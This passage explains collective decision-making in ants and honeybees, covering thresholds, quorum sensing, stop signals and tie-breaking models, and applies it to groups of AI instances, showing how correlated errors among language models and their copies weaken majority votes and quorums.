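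Differences between ants also help the colony choose the better nest. If all ants had the same threshold and made no errors, they would treat any two nests above that threshold alike. When thresholds vary, more ants accept the better nest, so the colony can show a graded preference even though each ant only accepts or rejects. Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, found that thresholds varied among workers of another ant species, *Myrmica kotokui*, whose colonies preferred the better of two options.

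Colonies choose a good nest even when it is 120 centimetres away and a poor one is only 30 centimetres away. An older explanation, that ants hesitate longer before recruiting to a poor nest, does not easily explain this, because the longer journey should cancel out any head start the hesitation gives the good nest. The threshold rule can also explain why ants seemed to hesitate. When researchers offered only a poor nest, most ants rejected it, searched, found nothing else and came back, perhaps several times, before accepting it.

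The rule can also produce behaviour that looks like comparison. In an earlier experiment with one good and one poor nest, 79% of active ants visited both, and 92% of the ants that switched nests recruited nestmates to the good one. The figures for simulated ants without memory were similar, at 85% and 98%.

A simulation can't show that real ants follow the rule, so the researchers also offered six colonies a choice of one good nest and two poor ones. They tagged 752 ants and looked for any that visited the good nest, then a poor one, and then moved on. An ant that had compared the two should prefer to return to the good nest, while one that hadn't should be just as likely to go to the other poor nest, which was equally close. Only 20 ants took this route, of which 11 returned to the good nest and 9 went to the other poor one.

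This fits the threshold rule, but it is weak evidence against comparison. With 20 ants, at least 15 would have had to return for the difference to be statistically significant. Robinson and colleagues also couldn't rule out that ants adjust their standard after each nest they see, because a model in which they do gave almost the same results.

There is better evidence that ants can compare nests when they are alone. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, gave isolated workers of a related species, *Temnothorax rugatulus*, either one nest or two. The ants took longer to decide when they had two. An ant with no memory should have decided sooner, because a second nest gives her another chance to find something acceptable. So although the threshold rule is enough to explain how a colony chooses, it doesn't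 cover everything an ant can do.

### Why bees need both dances and their own judgement

The few members of a colony that find the best site can bring in the rest only by influencing them, but influence can also spread mistakes. *Independence and interdependence in collective decision making* (List, Elsholtz and Seeley, 2008) uses a model of a honeybee swarm to separate these two effects.

The model has 200 scouts and five sites, with qualities of 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10. In each time period, a scout that isn't dancing finds a given site and starts to dance for it with probability

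p = (1 − λ)·π + λ·f

Here π is her chance of finding the site without help, which is 5% for each site, and f is the share of scouts already dancing for it. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, measures **interdependence**, or how much the dances affect where scouts go. If λ is 0.8 and 40% of scouts are dancing for a site, the probability is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.33.

How long a scout dances for a site depends on her own assessment of it, which is the site's true quality multiplied by a random error. The parameter σ sets the size of the error, so a typical scout is wrong by a factor of about 1.2 when σ is 0.2 and about 2.7 when σ is 1. **Independence** means that a scout bases her dance on this assessment, even if other bees influenced where she looked. A higher value of the parameter μ weakens independence, because μ is the probability that a scout instead mimics other dancers and dances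 for a time unrelated to the site's quality.

The researchers first set μ to zero and ran the model 250 times for each combination of λ and σ. They counted a clear win for a site if it had more than twice as many dancers as any other and more than 20% of all scouts were dancing. The best site won clearly in the following shares of runs:

| Interdependence | Accurate scouts (σ = 0.2) | Inaccurate scouts (σ = 1) |
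|---|---|---|
| High (λ = 0.8) | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| Medium (λ = 0.5) | 41.6% | 37.6% |
| Low (λ = 0.2) | 4.4% | 2.8% |

Interdependence made more difference than accuracy. When it was high, scouts usually agreed on the best site, even if they often misjudged a site by a factor of two or three. Accurate scouts rarely agreed on any site when interdependence was low. In nearly all the runs where the best site didn't clearly win, the scouts reached no agreement, and in very few did they agree on a worse site. If a site only needed more dancers than any other to win, the best one won at least 70% of runs in every setting.

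Without any interdependence, scouts fail to agree because they find all five sites equally often, and the number dancing for each site depends only on how long the dances last. The best site then has about ten dancers for every nine dancing for the second best, and nothing makes that lead grow.

Without independence, scouts still agree, but often on the wrong site. In one run with λ at 0.8 and every scout mimicking, support for the second-worst site suddenly snowballed. Any other site could have won the same way, because the outcome depended on which one happened to attract the first few dancers. List and colleagues compare this with choosing the busiest restaurant on an unfamiliar street, where the crowd isn't evidence of good food if the other diners chose the restaurant for the same reason.

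Good choices therefore require high interdependence and little mimicking. But interdependence can be too high. If λ is 1, scouts visit only sites that others already advertise, so they never discover new ones.

The model assumes that every site has an objective quality and that bees disagree only because they have different information. That assumption is reasonable for bees, but diners may disagree because they want different food. The model explains how a group can find what its members already want, but it does not settle whether interaction could give the group a new aim.

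### When colonies choose better than single ants

Sharing the work helps most when there are many options. Sasaki and Pratt (2012), in *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals*, gave ants a choice of eight nests, four good and four poor. Science News reports that isolated ants chose a good nest 50% of the time, no better than chance. Isolated ants usually chose correctly when there were only two nests. Colonies did equally well with two nests or eight, probably because each ant visited only one or two nests.

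Colonies are also harder than individual ants to mislead with a decoy, an option that is clearly worse than one of the others and so shouldn't affect the choice between them. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes an experiment in which 26 colonies split about equally between two nests. Researchers then added decoys, such as a nest that resembled one of the two but was even brighter inside. Decoys often make people and animals favour the option that looks better by comparison, but the colonies' preferences didn't change. Sasaki and Pratt's *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (2011) reports that isolated ants did change their preference after experiencing a decoy. If each ant in a colony judges one nest against her own standard, she doesn't make a comparison that a decoy could distort.

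Single ants do better than colonies when the choice is easy. In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013) offered ants a dark nest and a second nest whose brightness varied between tests. Colonies chose the darker nest more often than isolated ants did when the two nests were similar, but less often when the difference was large. In the easiest tests, isolated ants chose the darker nest 90% of the time and colonies 80%, according to Yong (2013), in *Madness of Crowds*.

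Both results can come from the same positive feedback. When the nests are similar, recruitment turns a small difference in how many ants accept each one into a large difference in support. But if many ants happen to find the poor nest early, recruitment can commit the colony to it before the good one gains support. A lone ant visits both nests and can easily see a large difference between them.

In the experiment by Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik, colonies also decided sooner with two nests to choose from than with one, while isolated ants took longer. A race between the nests would have this effect, because support would build up at each nest separately and the colony would move as soon as either had enough. Colonies were still almost as accurate as isolated ants, choosing the poor nest in about 18% of trials compared with about 16%.

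Colonies avoided irrational choices in the decoy tests, but any group that relies on positive feedback will make them under some conditions. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) shows mathematically that the strength of feedback that gives a group the best chance of choosing well depends on how many options it has. A group whose feedback suits two options may therefore change its preference when a third appears.

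### Where the colony's goal comes from

Finding a good home is a shared goal in the sense used earlier. Each ant has her own standard for a nest, and an isolated ant that can visit both nests usually chooses the better one. She would therefore still look for a good home if the rest of the colony were gone.

In the experiment with the doors, no ant had been inside both nests before the decision, so none could have ranked them from her own experience. The colony's behaviour showed a preference for the dark nest over the bright one, but no single ant's behaviour did. For half of the colonies, the researchers swapped the nests' positions between trials, and still no colony moved into the poor one, so the preference was for the nest's quality and not its position.

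A colony can serve its members' shared goal by making a choice that no member knows enough to make alone. This works because natural selection between colonies shaped the workers' standards and how they influence one another. Leonard and Levin (2022), in *Collective intelligence as a public good*, point out that when selection acts mainly on individuals instead, their interests can conflict with the group's.

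The bees' loss of interest is a likely example of such tuning. Seeley and colleagues varied the rate of this loss in a model of a swarm. The swarm took longer to decide when dances shortened too quickly, and often split between sites when they shortened too slowly. A loss of 15 to 20 dance circuits per trip gave a good balance, and real bees lose about 15.

Natural selection does not fix every detail of the standard, because experience can change ants' priorities. Ants usually care most about brightness. Chan, Weinberg and colleagues (2026) found in *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* that colonies almost always chose a dark nest with a low ceiling over a bright one with a high ceiling, although earlier work suggested that ants prefer high ceilings. But in experiments described in Arizona State University's *ASU scientists discover that ants,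 like humans, can change their priorities*, colonies that had repeatedly chosen between nests by entrance size later gave less weight to light.

If a collective of AI instances chose the way a colony does, testing one instance alone would reveal the group's standard for judging options but not which option the group would choose. That would also depend on which instance found which option first and how strongly the instances influenced one another.

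In some cases, however, the standard itself depends on the group. In *The emergence of a collective sensory response threshold in ant colonies*, Gal and Kronauer (2022) studied the temperature at which colonies of the clonal raider ant leave a warming nest. Larger colonies left at higher temperatures. In their model, this happens because ants both stimulate and inhibit one another's movement, and the balance depends on colony size. Each ant may aim to avoid heat, but testing one alone wouldn't reveal how much heat her colony will tolerate.

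## Quorum thresholds and why copies are poor independent voters

Recruitment builds up support for a nest, but at some point the colony has to stop searching and move. Ants and bees use a **quorum threshold**, committing to a site once enough of them are there. (In a committee, a quorum is instead the number of members who must attend for a vote to count.) A collective of AI instances could similarly act once enough of them agree. But a quorum filters out mistakes only if members tend to make them independently, and copies of one model share the weights that produce many of their mistakes.

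### From inspection to commitment

Only about a third of a rock ant colony's workers recruit during a move, according to *Quorum sensing, recruitment, and collective decision-making during colony emigration*. They start with tandem runs and switch to carrying nestmates, which is three times faster, once the new nest is crowded enough. In the experiments in *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality* (Franks, Stuttard and colleagues, 2015), they switched when the new nest held between 4 and 18 ants, and larger colonies waited for more ants before switching.

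Pratt (2005), in *Quorum sensing by encounter rates in the ant Temnothorax albipennis*, showed that an ant responds to how often she bumps into nestmates, so she doesn't need to count them. When Pratt prevented ants in a crowded nest from touching one another, they went on leading tandem runs as if the nest were empty. In a smaller nest, where fewer ants produce the same rate of encounters, they switched from tandem runs to carrying at a lower population but at the same encounter rate as in a larger nest.

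Sensing the quorum takes an ant about two minutes. After she starts carrying nestmates, her visits become shorter by about that much, and she no longer checks whether the crowd is still there. According to Stroeymeyt, Giurfa and Franks (2017), in *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants*, workers that arrive after the quorum is met commit to the nest whatever their own opinion of it. A colony can therefore carry out a decision that some of its members would have rejected.

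Honeybees have a similar switch. Before a swarm takes off, scouts produce a vibrating signal called piping, which makes the other bees warm their flight muscles to about 35°C. By then the dancing scouts usually agree on one site, so biologists had suggested that scouts wait for the dances to become unanimous. In *Choosing a home*, Seeley and Visscher (2003) tested whether scouts wait for this agreement or for a large enough crowd at one site. They gave four swarms a choice of two nest boxes, filmed the dances, recorded the piping and counted the bees at each box every five minutes.

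Piping consistently began after 10 to 15 or more bees had gathered at one box. In one swarm, it began twice while the dances were almost evenly divided between the two boxes. Later that day, it stopped when storm clouds arrived, although the dances were still unanimous. So agreement among the dancers was neither necessary nor sufficient for piping. Seeley and Visscher suggest that a quorum balances speed and accuracy better than unanimity, because the swarm doesn't have to wait for the last supporters of other sites to give up.

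### Trading accuracy for speed

A higher quorum threshold makes a colony wait for more ants to find the nest suitable. Masuda, O'Shea-Wheller and colleagues (2015), in *Computational model of collective nest selection by ants with heterogeneous acceptance thresholds*, modelled the effect in colonies where some ants accept any nest and others accept only a good one. In their equations for an infinitely large colony, the good nest always reaches the quorum before the poor one, whatever the threshold. But in a simulated colony of 100 ants, the poor nest can reach the quorum first by chance, so changing the threshold trades speed against accuracy.

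Real rock ants lower their quorum threshold when conditions are harsh, so they move sooner but risk accepting a worse nest.

A quick decision doesn't guarantee a quick move, though. *Speed versus accuracy in decision-making ants* points out that ants learn the route to the new nest by following a tandem run but not by being carried. If the colony commits early, few ants know the way, so few can carry the rest. In the worst case, a low threshold would produce both more errors and a slower move. The ants reduce this problem with reverse tandem runs, in which one ant leads another from the new nest back to the old one. In the experiments, these runs brought lost scouts back to work and helped keep the move fast.

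More information can improve speed and accuracy together. In *Improving Decision Speed, Accuracy and Group Cohesion through Early Information Gathering*, Stroeymeyt, Giurfa and Franks (2010) let 22 rock ant colonies choose between a good nest and a mediocre one, once after a week in which they could explore both and once without that preparation. The colonies moved faster and favoured the good nest more strongly when they already knew both. Similarly, *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* reports that colonies chose more accurately, but no more slowly, when the nests differed in more respects. The trade-off between speed and accuracy therefore applies mainly when the available information stays the same.

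### Averaging a nest that keeps changing

A colony can also learn something from a quorum that it can't learn from a single brief visit. Franks and colleagues gave rock ants a choice between a nest that was always mediocre and one that alternated between good and poor. They changed the second nest by adding and removing a red filter that darkened it, so that it was good for 25%, 50% or 75% of each ten-minute cycle.

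Thirty colonies took part in 60 trials and reached a quorum within three hours in 44 of them. In those trials, they chose the changing nest with the following probabilities:

| Share of time the nest was good | Probability of choosing it |
|---|---|
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 48% |
| 75% | 81% |

Only the difference between the first and last rows was statistically significant, but we would expect this pattern if colonies responded to the nest's average quality.

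The likely mechanism is that ants tend to stay in a nest while it is good and drift away while it is poor, so the number inside reflects a running average of its quality. Most ants in this experiment also found the nests by themselves, since both nests were close to the old one and there was less than one tandem run per move on average. The number of ants in each nest was therefore close to a count of separate judgements. Some ants may also have averaged over several visits of their own, but counting the ants in each nest can't show whether they did.

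In the researchers' model, an ant that discovers a nest has an 86% chance of eventually accepting it if the nest is always good, 71% if it is mediocre and 57% if it is always poor. A changing nest filled up almost exactly like a constant one with the same average properties. However, the simulated colonies didn't reach a quorum within three hours, while most of the real ones did, so the model is better evidence about how ants accumulate than about when they commit.

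### The quorum response

A common formula gives the probability p that a member commits to an option:

p = x^k / (x^k + T^k)

Here x is the number of members already at the option, T is the threshold and k is the steepness of the response. T determines where the change happens, because p is exactly 50% when x equals T. The larger k is, the more abruptly p rises around that point. With a threshold of 10, the formula gives:

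| Members present | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% | 0.01% | almost 0% |
| 5 | 33% | 20% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 67% | 80% | 94% | 99.6% |

When k is 1, even a single supporter has some influence. When k is 8, five supporters have almost no influence and twenty are nearly always enough. *Parasite-infected sticklebacks increase the risk-taking behaviour of uninfected group members*, which uses this formula to study fish, counts a response as a quorum response if k is at least 2.

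Ants that know a nest well rely less on how many other ants are in it. Stroeymeyt and colleagues fitted a version of the formula with an extra parameter, the probability that an ant starts carrying when no other ants are in the nest. It was 89% for ants that had visited the nest at least 37 times before the move, 23% for those that had visited 17 to 36 times, and zero for those that had visited less often. The best-informed ants were therefore more likely to act before the quorum and had the most influence on the colony's choice.

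Experiments with sticklebacks show why steepness matters. In *Quorum decision-making facilitates information transfer in fish shoals* (2008), Ward, Sumpter and colleagues towed replica fish into one arm of a Y-shaped maze. Single fish and pairs tended to follow one replica, but groups of four or eight tended to follow only when there were two replicas. A steepness k of about 3.2 fitted this behaviour best, in a variant of the formula whose threshold also depends on how many fish are undecided.

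The researchers then simulated fish that chose the safe arm two thirds of the time when alone. Copying others didn't reduce errors when k was 1. Larger values of k reduced errors in groups of 8 and 16, though they decided somewhat more slowly, but groups of 2 and 4 gained little. Larger values help because independent mistakes rarely coincide. If one fish in twenty goes the wrong way, two fish that choose separately will both go wrong only once in 400 times.

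This protection fails if the mistakes aren't independent. When the researchers towed two or more replicas past a model predator, groups of four or eight fish followed them into danger 30–40% of the time. Without replicas to follow, a fish passed the predator in only one of twenty trials. The replicas went the same way because one person was moving them, but to the fish they looked like several individuals making the same choice.

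### Twenty judges and one threshold

Suppose twenty judges vote on an option. Each accepts a good option with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.4. If they judge independently, the probability that at least q of them accept is

P = Σ C(20, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(20 − j), summed from j = q to 20

where p is 0.6 or 0.4, and C(20, j) is the number of ways to pick j judges out of twenty. The results for four different quorums are:

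| Quorum | Good option passes | Bad option passes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 97.9% | 58.4% |
| 10 | 87.2% | 24.5% |
| 12 | 59.6% | 5.7% |
| 14 | 25.0% | 0.6% |

A single judge is only 1.5 times as likely to accept the good option as the bad one. With a quorum of 12, the good option is more than ten times as likely to pass as the bad one, but it now fails about 40% of the time. A higher quorum also takes longer to fill. If a new judge arrives every minute, the good option needs about 17 minutes on average to collect ten acceptances and 20 minutes to collect twelve.

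The best quorum isn't always close to half the group. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* shows that it depends on how often members accept bad options and how often they reject good ones. Suppose 20 judges each accept good options with probability 0.9 and bad ones with probability 0.6. A simple majority of 11 would pass a bad option 75.5% of the time. A quorum of 16 would cut this to 5.1% and still pass a good option 95.7% of the time.

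All these figures assume that the judges vote independently. If the original twenty judges instead always voted the same way, either all of them would accept an option or none would. Every quorum from 1 to 20 would then pass the good option 60% of the time and the bad one 40% of the time, the same as a single judge.

### Counting effective voters

Most groups fall between these extremes. One way to measure where is the **effective number of voters**:

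n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. A correlation of 0 means that one voter's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 means that they always err together.

The formula for the effective number of votes, n_eff, comes from the variance of an average. If each vote has variance σ², the average of n independent votes has variance σ²/n. If each pair of votes has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. n_eff is the number of independent votes whose average would have this same variance. For twenty voters with a correlation of 0.5, it is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more voters would hardly help, because n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

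The same correlation can arise in different ways, so an effective number of 1.9 doesn't determine how often a quorum will fail. Suppose the twenty judges share one verdict half the time and judge independently the other half. Their correlation is then 0.5, and a quorum of 12 passes the bad option 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5.7% = 22.8% of the time, four times the rate for independent judges. Even if all twenty had to accept, the bad option would still pass 20% of the time, and the good one would pass only 30% of the time.

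### How often language models make the same mistakes

Language models err on the same questions often enough that a large panel is little better than a small one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common human label.

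The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous votes were wrong 9.1% of the time.

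Some of this overlap could reflect ambiguous sentences, on which people disagree too. But Kohli's simulation of independent judges already allowed for item difficulty, which explained only 6.8% of the shortfall in accuracy. Even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, there were only 2.7 effective voters. Assuming annotators are interchangeable, Kohli estimates that ten people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on such tasks.

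*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the overlap differently, by how often two models choose the same wrong answer. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time in a public collection of test results from 349 models, and 60% of the time in another covering 71 models. These rates were about double the baselines or higher. Models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong answers, as did more accurate models. Kohli's panel included older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its exact figures may not apply to models from late 2026, but greater accuracy alone gives no reason to expect more independence.

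Forecasts seem to overlap even more. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent voters. The paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. However, some of the correlation in either group comes from the events, because a surprising outcome makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction. A fair comparison would need people and models to answer the same questions.

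For a pair of models, the practical danger is that both accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement and split its probability into two parts:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the first and second models accept a false claim. The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second comes from correlation. If each model accepts 40% of false claims, both accept the same false claim 16% of the time when their errors are independent and 28% of the time when the correlation is 0.5.

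Gorbett and colleagues measured this with 15 openly available models on five datasets. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer "yes", both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims on average. For some pairs, up to 37% of the claims that both accepted were false.

Contradictions can reveal some of these errors even when the right answers are unknown. If both models accept that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and also that it is larger, both have made a mistake. With the same correction for "yes" answers, such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false agreements in the models' text answers. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, so its answers were consistent and did not reveal the error.

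### Why copies may be worse

These studies compare different models, but many AI collectives are made up of copies of one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* includes a pair that is close to being copies, a language-only Llama model from Meta and another Llama model that builds on it and can also process images. When both were wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time.

Random draws don't necessarily make copies independent. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs with identical set-ups soon diverge, but diverging runs can still make the same mistake. Random draws also help only with questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

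Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions. It always answers 60 of them correctly, always gets another 20 wrong, and has a 25% chance of being wrong on each of the remaining 20. One copy makes 25 errors on average. Twenty copies voting by majority will get nearly all of the uncertain questions right, but they will still miss the 20 that every copy gets wrong, so the error rate falls only to slightly above 20%. Adding more copies can't bring it below 20%.

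For copies that receive the same prompt, the correlation of errors across questions is

ρ = Var(e) / (ē(1 − ē))

where e is the probability of an error on a given question and ē is its average over all questions. In this example, Var(e) is 0.15 and ē is 0.25, so ρ is 0.15/0.1875 = 0.8. Twenty copies amount to about 1.2 effective voters, although each draws its words at random and none sees another's answer. A model whose chance of error was the same on every question would have a correlation of zero.

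If twenty copies approve the same faulty code and each would have approved it alone, no group-level goal is needed to explain their agreement, though an observer could mistake it for one. Testing one copy several times would reveal the problem. Shared errors can still trigger a collective commitment. If later members follow the quorum as ants do, they will join in even when they would have judged the option correctly themselves.

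### Do different prompts, models or evidence help?

Kohli repeated the test with reworded instructions, with the possible answers in reverse order and with more randomness in the models' choice of words. The effective number of voters stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. However, all nine judges received the same prompt in each test. If one wording caused shared mistakes, replacing it for all nine might only cause different shared mistakes, so the results don't settle whether giving each judge a different prompt would help.

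Using models from different developers helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 across families, and the three most strongly correlated pairs all came from different families. Taking only the best judge from each of the seven families gave 1.93 effective voters, fewer than the full panel gave. Even the more sophisticated ways of combining votes that worked reliably closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

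Gorbett and colleagues found a larger difference between families but little practical benefit. They used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it represents a claim as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

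Their formula shows why a more accurate judge can help more than one whose errors are less correlated with the other's. Suppose two judges each accept 40% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. They will both accept a false claim 23.2% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 lowers this to 20.8%, while halving each judge's error rate instead lowers it to 8.8%. Anyone who requires several instances to approve an action should therefore consider how accurate each one is, as well as how much they differ.

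Giving instances separate evidence is the closest equivalent to ants inspecting a nest at different times. Suppose twenty instances in the housing office must decide whether a landlord has repaired a boiler. If they all read only the landlord's report, one false sentence can mislead them all. If some instead read the tenant's messages and others read the heating meter, the false report will mislead only some of them. This would remove errors that come from a shared source, but copies could still misinterpret each source in the same way because they share weights.

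The panel studies can't show how much this would help, because all the models in each study judged the same items. A direct test would give every copy in one group the same documents and each copy in another group its own separately collected documents, then compare how often errors coincide within each group.

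## How colonies correct errors, and when they cannot

Recruitment and quorums can also commit a colony to the wrong home, because both add to the support a site already has. Colonies have several ways to weaken or reverse support for the wrong site, but each works only under certain conditions, and some groups of ants lack the one they need.

### Forgetting and fresh inspection

A honeybee scout gradually shortens her dances for a site whether or not she has learned anything new about it, which works as a kind of forgetting. Support for a site lasts only if new scouts keep replacing those that drop out, so an early mistake loses its influence. Reina, Marshall and colleagues (2016), in *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees*, point out that giving up on a site also keeps a swarm flexible, because no bee is stuck with her first choice.

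Scouts lose interest in excellent sites too, though, so forgetting weakens good judgements as well as mistakes. When two sites are equally good, support for both fades at the same rate, so forgetting doesn't help the colony choose between them.

Each recruited ant judges the nest herself before she recruits others, so the result of a fresh inspection depends on the nest's quality. With the acceptance rates that Robinson and colleagues used in their simulations, a good nest is about three times as likely as a poor one to pass one inspection and ten times as likely to pass two. Each further inspection widens the gap, as long as the ants' errors are independent.

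Among rock ants, this protection ends once a quorum is reached, because ants that arrive later commit to the nest however they assess it. An error that gets past the quorum has to be corrected another way.

### Workers with different standards

Inspections correct more errors if some workers accept only a good nest. Masuda and colleagues tested this in their simulated colonies by varying H, the fraction of these choosy ants. At the start, 30 of each colony's 100 ants were scouts, divided equally between the two nests, and the colony chose the first nest to hold 50 ants.

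If H is zero, the ants treat the two nests alike and choose the good one only half the time. Accuracy improved as H increased. A higher H also made the colony faster when choosy ants left the poor nest for the good one fairly quickly. When they lingered, it made the colony slower, because the good nest could not reach its quorum without them. A similar trade-off between speed and accuracy appeared when the quorum was low or when ants began recruiting soon after accepting a nest.

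By rough estimates, real ants fall in the range where the model predicts no such trade-off. The model also predicts that preventing choosy ants from switching to the good nest makes the colony slower and less accurate, although it still chooses correctly about 70% of the time. But the experiment with automatic doors found no clear effect on real colonies. Masuda and colleagues suggest that it was too small to reveal one.

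The model also doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because raising H makes the average ant choosier. Under the model's rules, a colony of only choosy ants would never pick the poor nest over the good one, so it would be more accurate than any mixed colony. But if only poor nests were available, no ant would recruit and the colony would never move. The less demanding ants in a mixed colony let it settle for a poor nest, though slowly. A mixed colony can do reasonably well in both situations without any ant knowing which one the colony is in.

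### Stop signals between rival camps

Honeybees can also interrupt one another. The **stop signal** is a brief vibration at about 350 hertz, which a bee usually delivers by butting her head against a dancer. For example, a forager that is attacked at a food source returns to the hive and signals to dancers advertising that source. According to *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size*, a single signal is unlikely to end a dance, but the effects of repeated signals add up. Artificial stop signals played through the honeycomb shortened foragers' dances by 59%.

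In experiments published in 2012, Seeley, Visscher and several other biologists looked for stop signals in swarms choosing a home. They filmed 40 dancers close up and recorded the sounds. Of these, 23 received a total of 109 stop signals, and they stopped dancing an average of 36 seconds after the first one. The team then analysed 109 dances in three more swarms and found that the signals were concentrated towards the end of each dance. The signals probably caused the dances to end, because if they had simply become more common the longer a dance lasted, long dances would have attracted many by their midpoint, and they did not.

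To find out which scouts signal to which dancers, the researchers took two swarms, one at a time, to an island with no natural nesting cavities. They gave each swarm two identical nest boxes and painted the scouts pink at one box and yellow at the other. While the swarms were deciding, dancers received 213 signals from scouts that had visited the other box and 24 from scouts that had visited their own. Rivals sent about nine out of ten signals, far more than their numbers would explain. The bees probably didn't rely on the paint, because unpainted dancers in the earlier swarms also received signals. They may have recognised rivals by the location their dances indicated or by their smell.

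Biologists call this mutual suppression **cross-inhibition**. In two other swarms that had only one box, 26% of dancers received stop signals while the swarms were deciding, compared with 66% in the swarms with two boxes.

The pattern changed once piping began, which meant that one site had reached its quorum. Scouts now signalled to dancers for both boxes roughly in proportion to the number of scouts from each. *Moving without a purpose*, a study of how swarms find their way, suggests that this general silencing keeps scouts on the swarm so that they can guide it. The same signal can therefore suppress a rival option before a decision and help carry out the decision afterwards. (HOLD and VETO messages among AI agents are a rough counterpart.)

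### How much inhibition breaks a tie

Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analysed a model based on these experiments. Let A and B be the shares of scouts that support each of two sites, and let U = 1 − A − B be the share that supports neither. If both sites have the same value v, and we ignore random variation, support changes as follows:

dA/dt = vU − A/v + vUA − σAB

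dB/dt = vU − B/v + vUB − σAB

The left side of the first equation is the rate at which support for site A changes. The terms on the right stand for:

- **vU:** uncommitted scouts find the site by themselves and start to support it, which happens faster for better sites.
- **A/v:** supporters give up, which happens more slowly for better sites.
- **vUA:** supporters recruit uncommitted scouts.
- **σAB:** supporters of site B stop supporters of site A, who become uncommitted again. The parameter σ is the strength of stop signalling.

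Suppose A is slightly ahead. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows what happens to its lead:

d(A − B)/dt = (A − B)(vU − 1/v)

The lead grows if supporters recruit new scouts faster than they give up, which happens when vU is greater than 1/v, or equivalently when U is greater than 1/v². The stop-signal terms cancel because stop signals remove the same number of supporters from each side. They help to break a tie only indirectly, by returning scouts to the uncommitted pool, where the larger side can recruit more of them.

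For example, if v is 2, a lead grows only when more than 25% of scouts are uncommitted. Without stop signals, the swarm settles into a tie with 46% of scouts committed to each site and 8% uncommitted, so any small lead shrinks. If σ is 8, a tie would have 32% committed to each site and 37% uncommitted, so a small lead grows until one site dominates.

The critical strength, σ*, is the one at which a tie leaves exactly U = 1/v². The remaining scouts are divided equally, so

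A = B = (1 − 1/v²)/2 = (v² − 1)/(2v²)

In a steady tie, dA/dt is zero. At this value of U, recruitment adds vUA = A/v supporters, exactly as many as give up. These two terms cancel, and vU equals 1/v, so what remains of the first equation is 1/v = σA². Solving for σ gives

σ* = 1/(vA²) = 4v³/(v² − 1)²

Better sites therefore need less inhibition to break a tie:

| Value of both sites (v) | Uncommitted share needed (1/v²) | Critical stop-signal strength (σ*) |
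|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 3.56 |
| 3 | 11% | 1.69 |
| 4 | 6% | 1.14 |
| 5 | 4% | 0.87 |

Above the critical strength, the swarm chooses one of the two sites at random. For large v, σ* is close to 4/v, which is why *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees* (Gray, Franci and colleagues, 2017) describes it as inversely proportional to the sites' value. If v is 1 or less, no amount of stop signalling is enough, because more than 100% of the scouts would have to be uncommitted. The units are the model's own, so we can't use the table to work out how many signals a real swarm needs.

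A tie between two poor sites can be useful, because it leaves the swarm time to find something better. In a simulation by Pais and colleagues, a swarm stayed divided between two poor sites until scouts found a better one, which it then chose. But a real swarm can't wait indefinitely, because it lives on the honey its members carried from the old hive. Pais and colleagues suggest that the swarm could gradually increase stop signalling until even poor sites exceed the critical level.

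Stop signals break ties only if bees direct them at dancers for rival sites. If bees stopped every dancer they met, the larger side would lose more supporters and its lead would shrink. Seeley, Visscher and their co-workers found that a swarm that did this would stay tied between equal sites.

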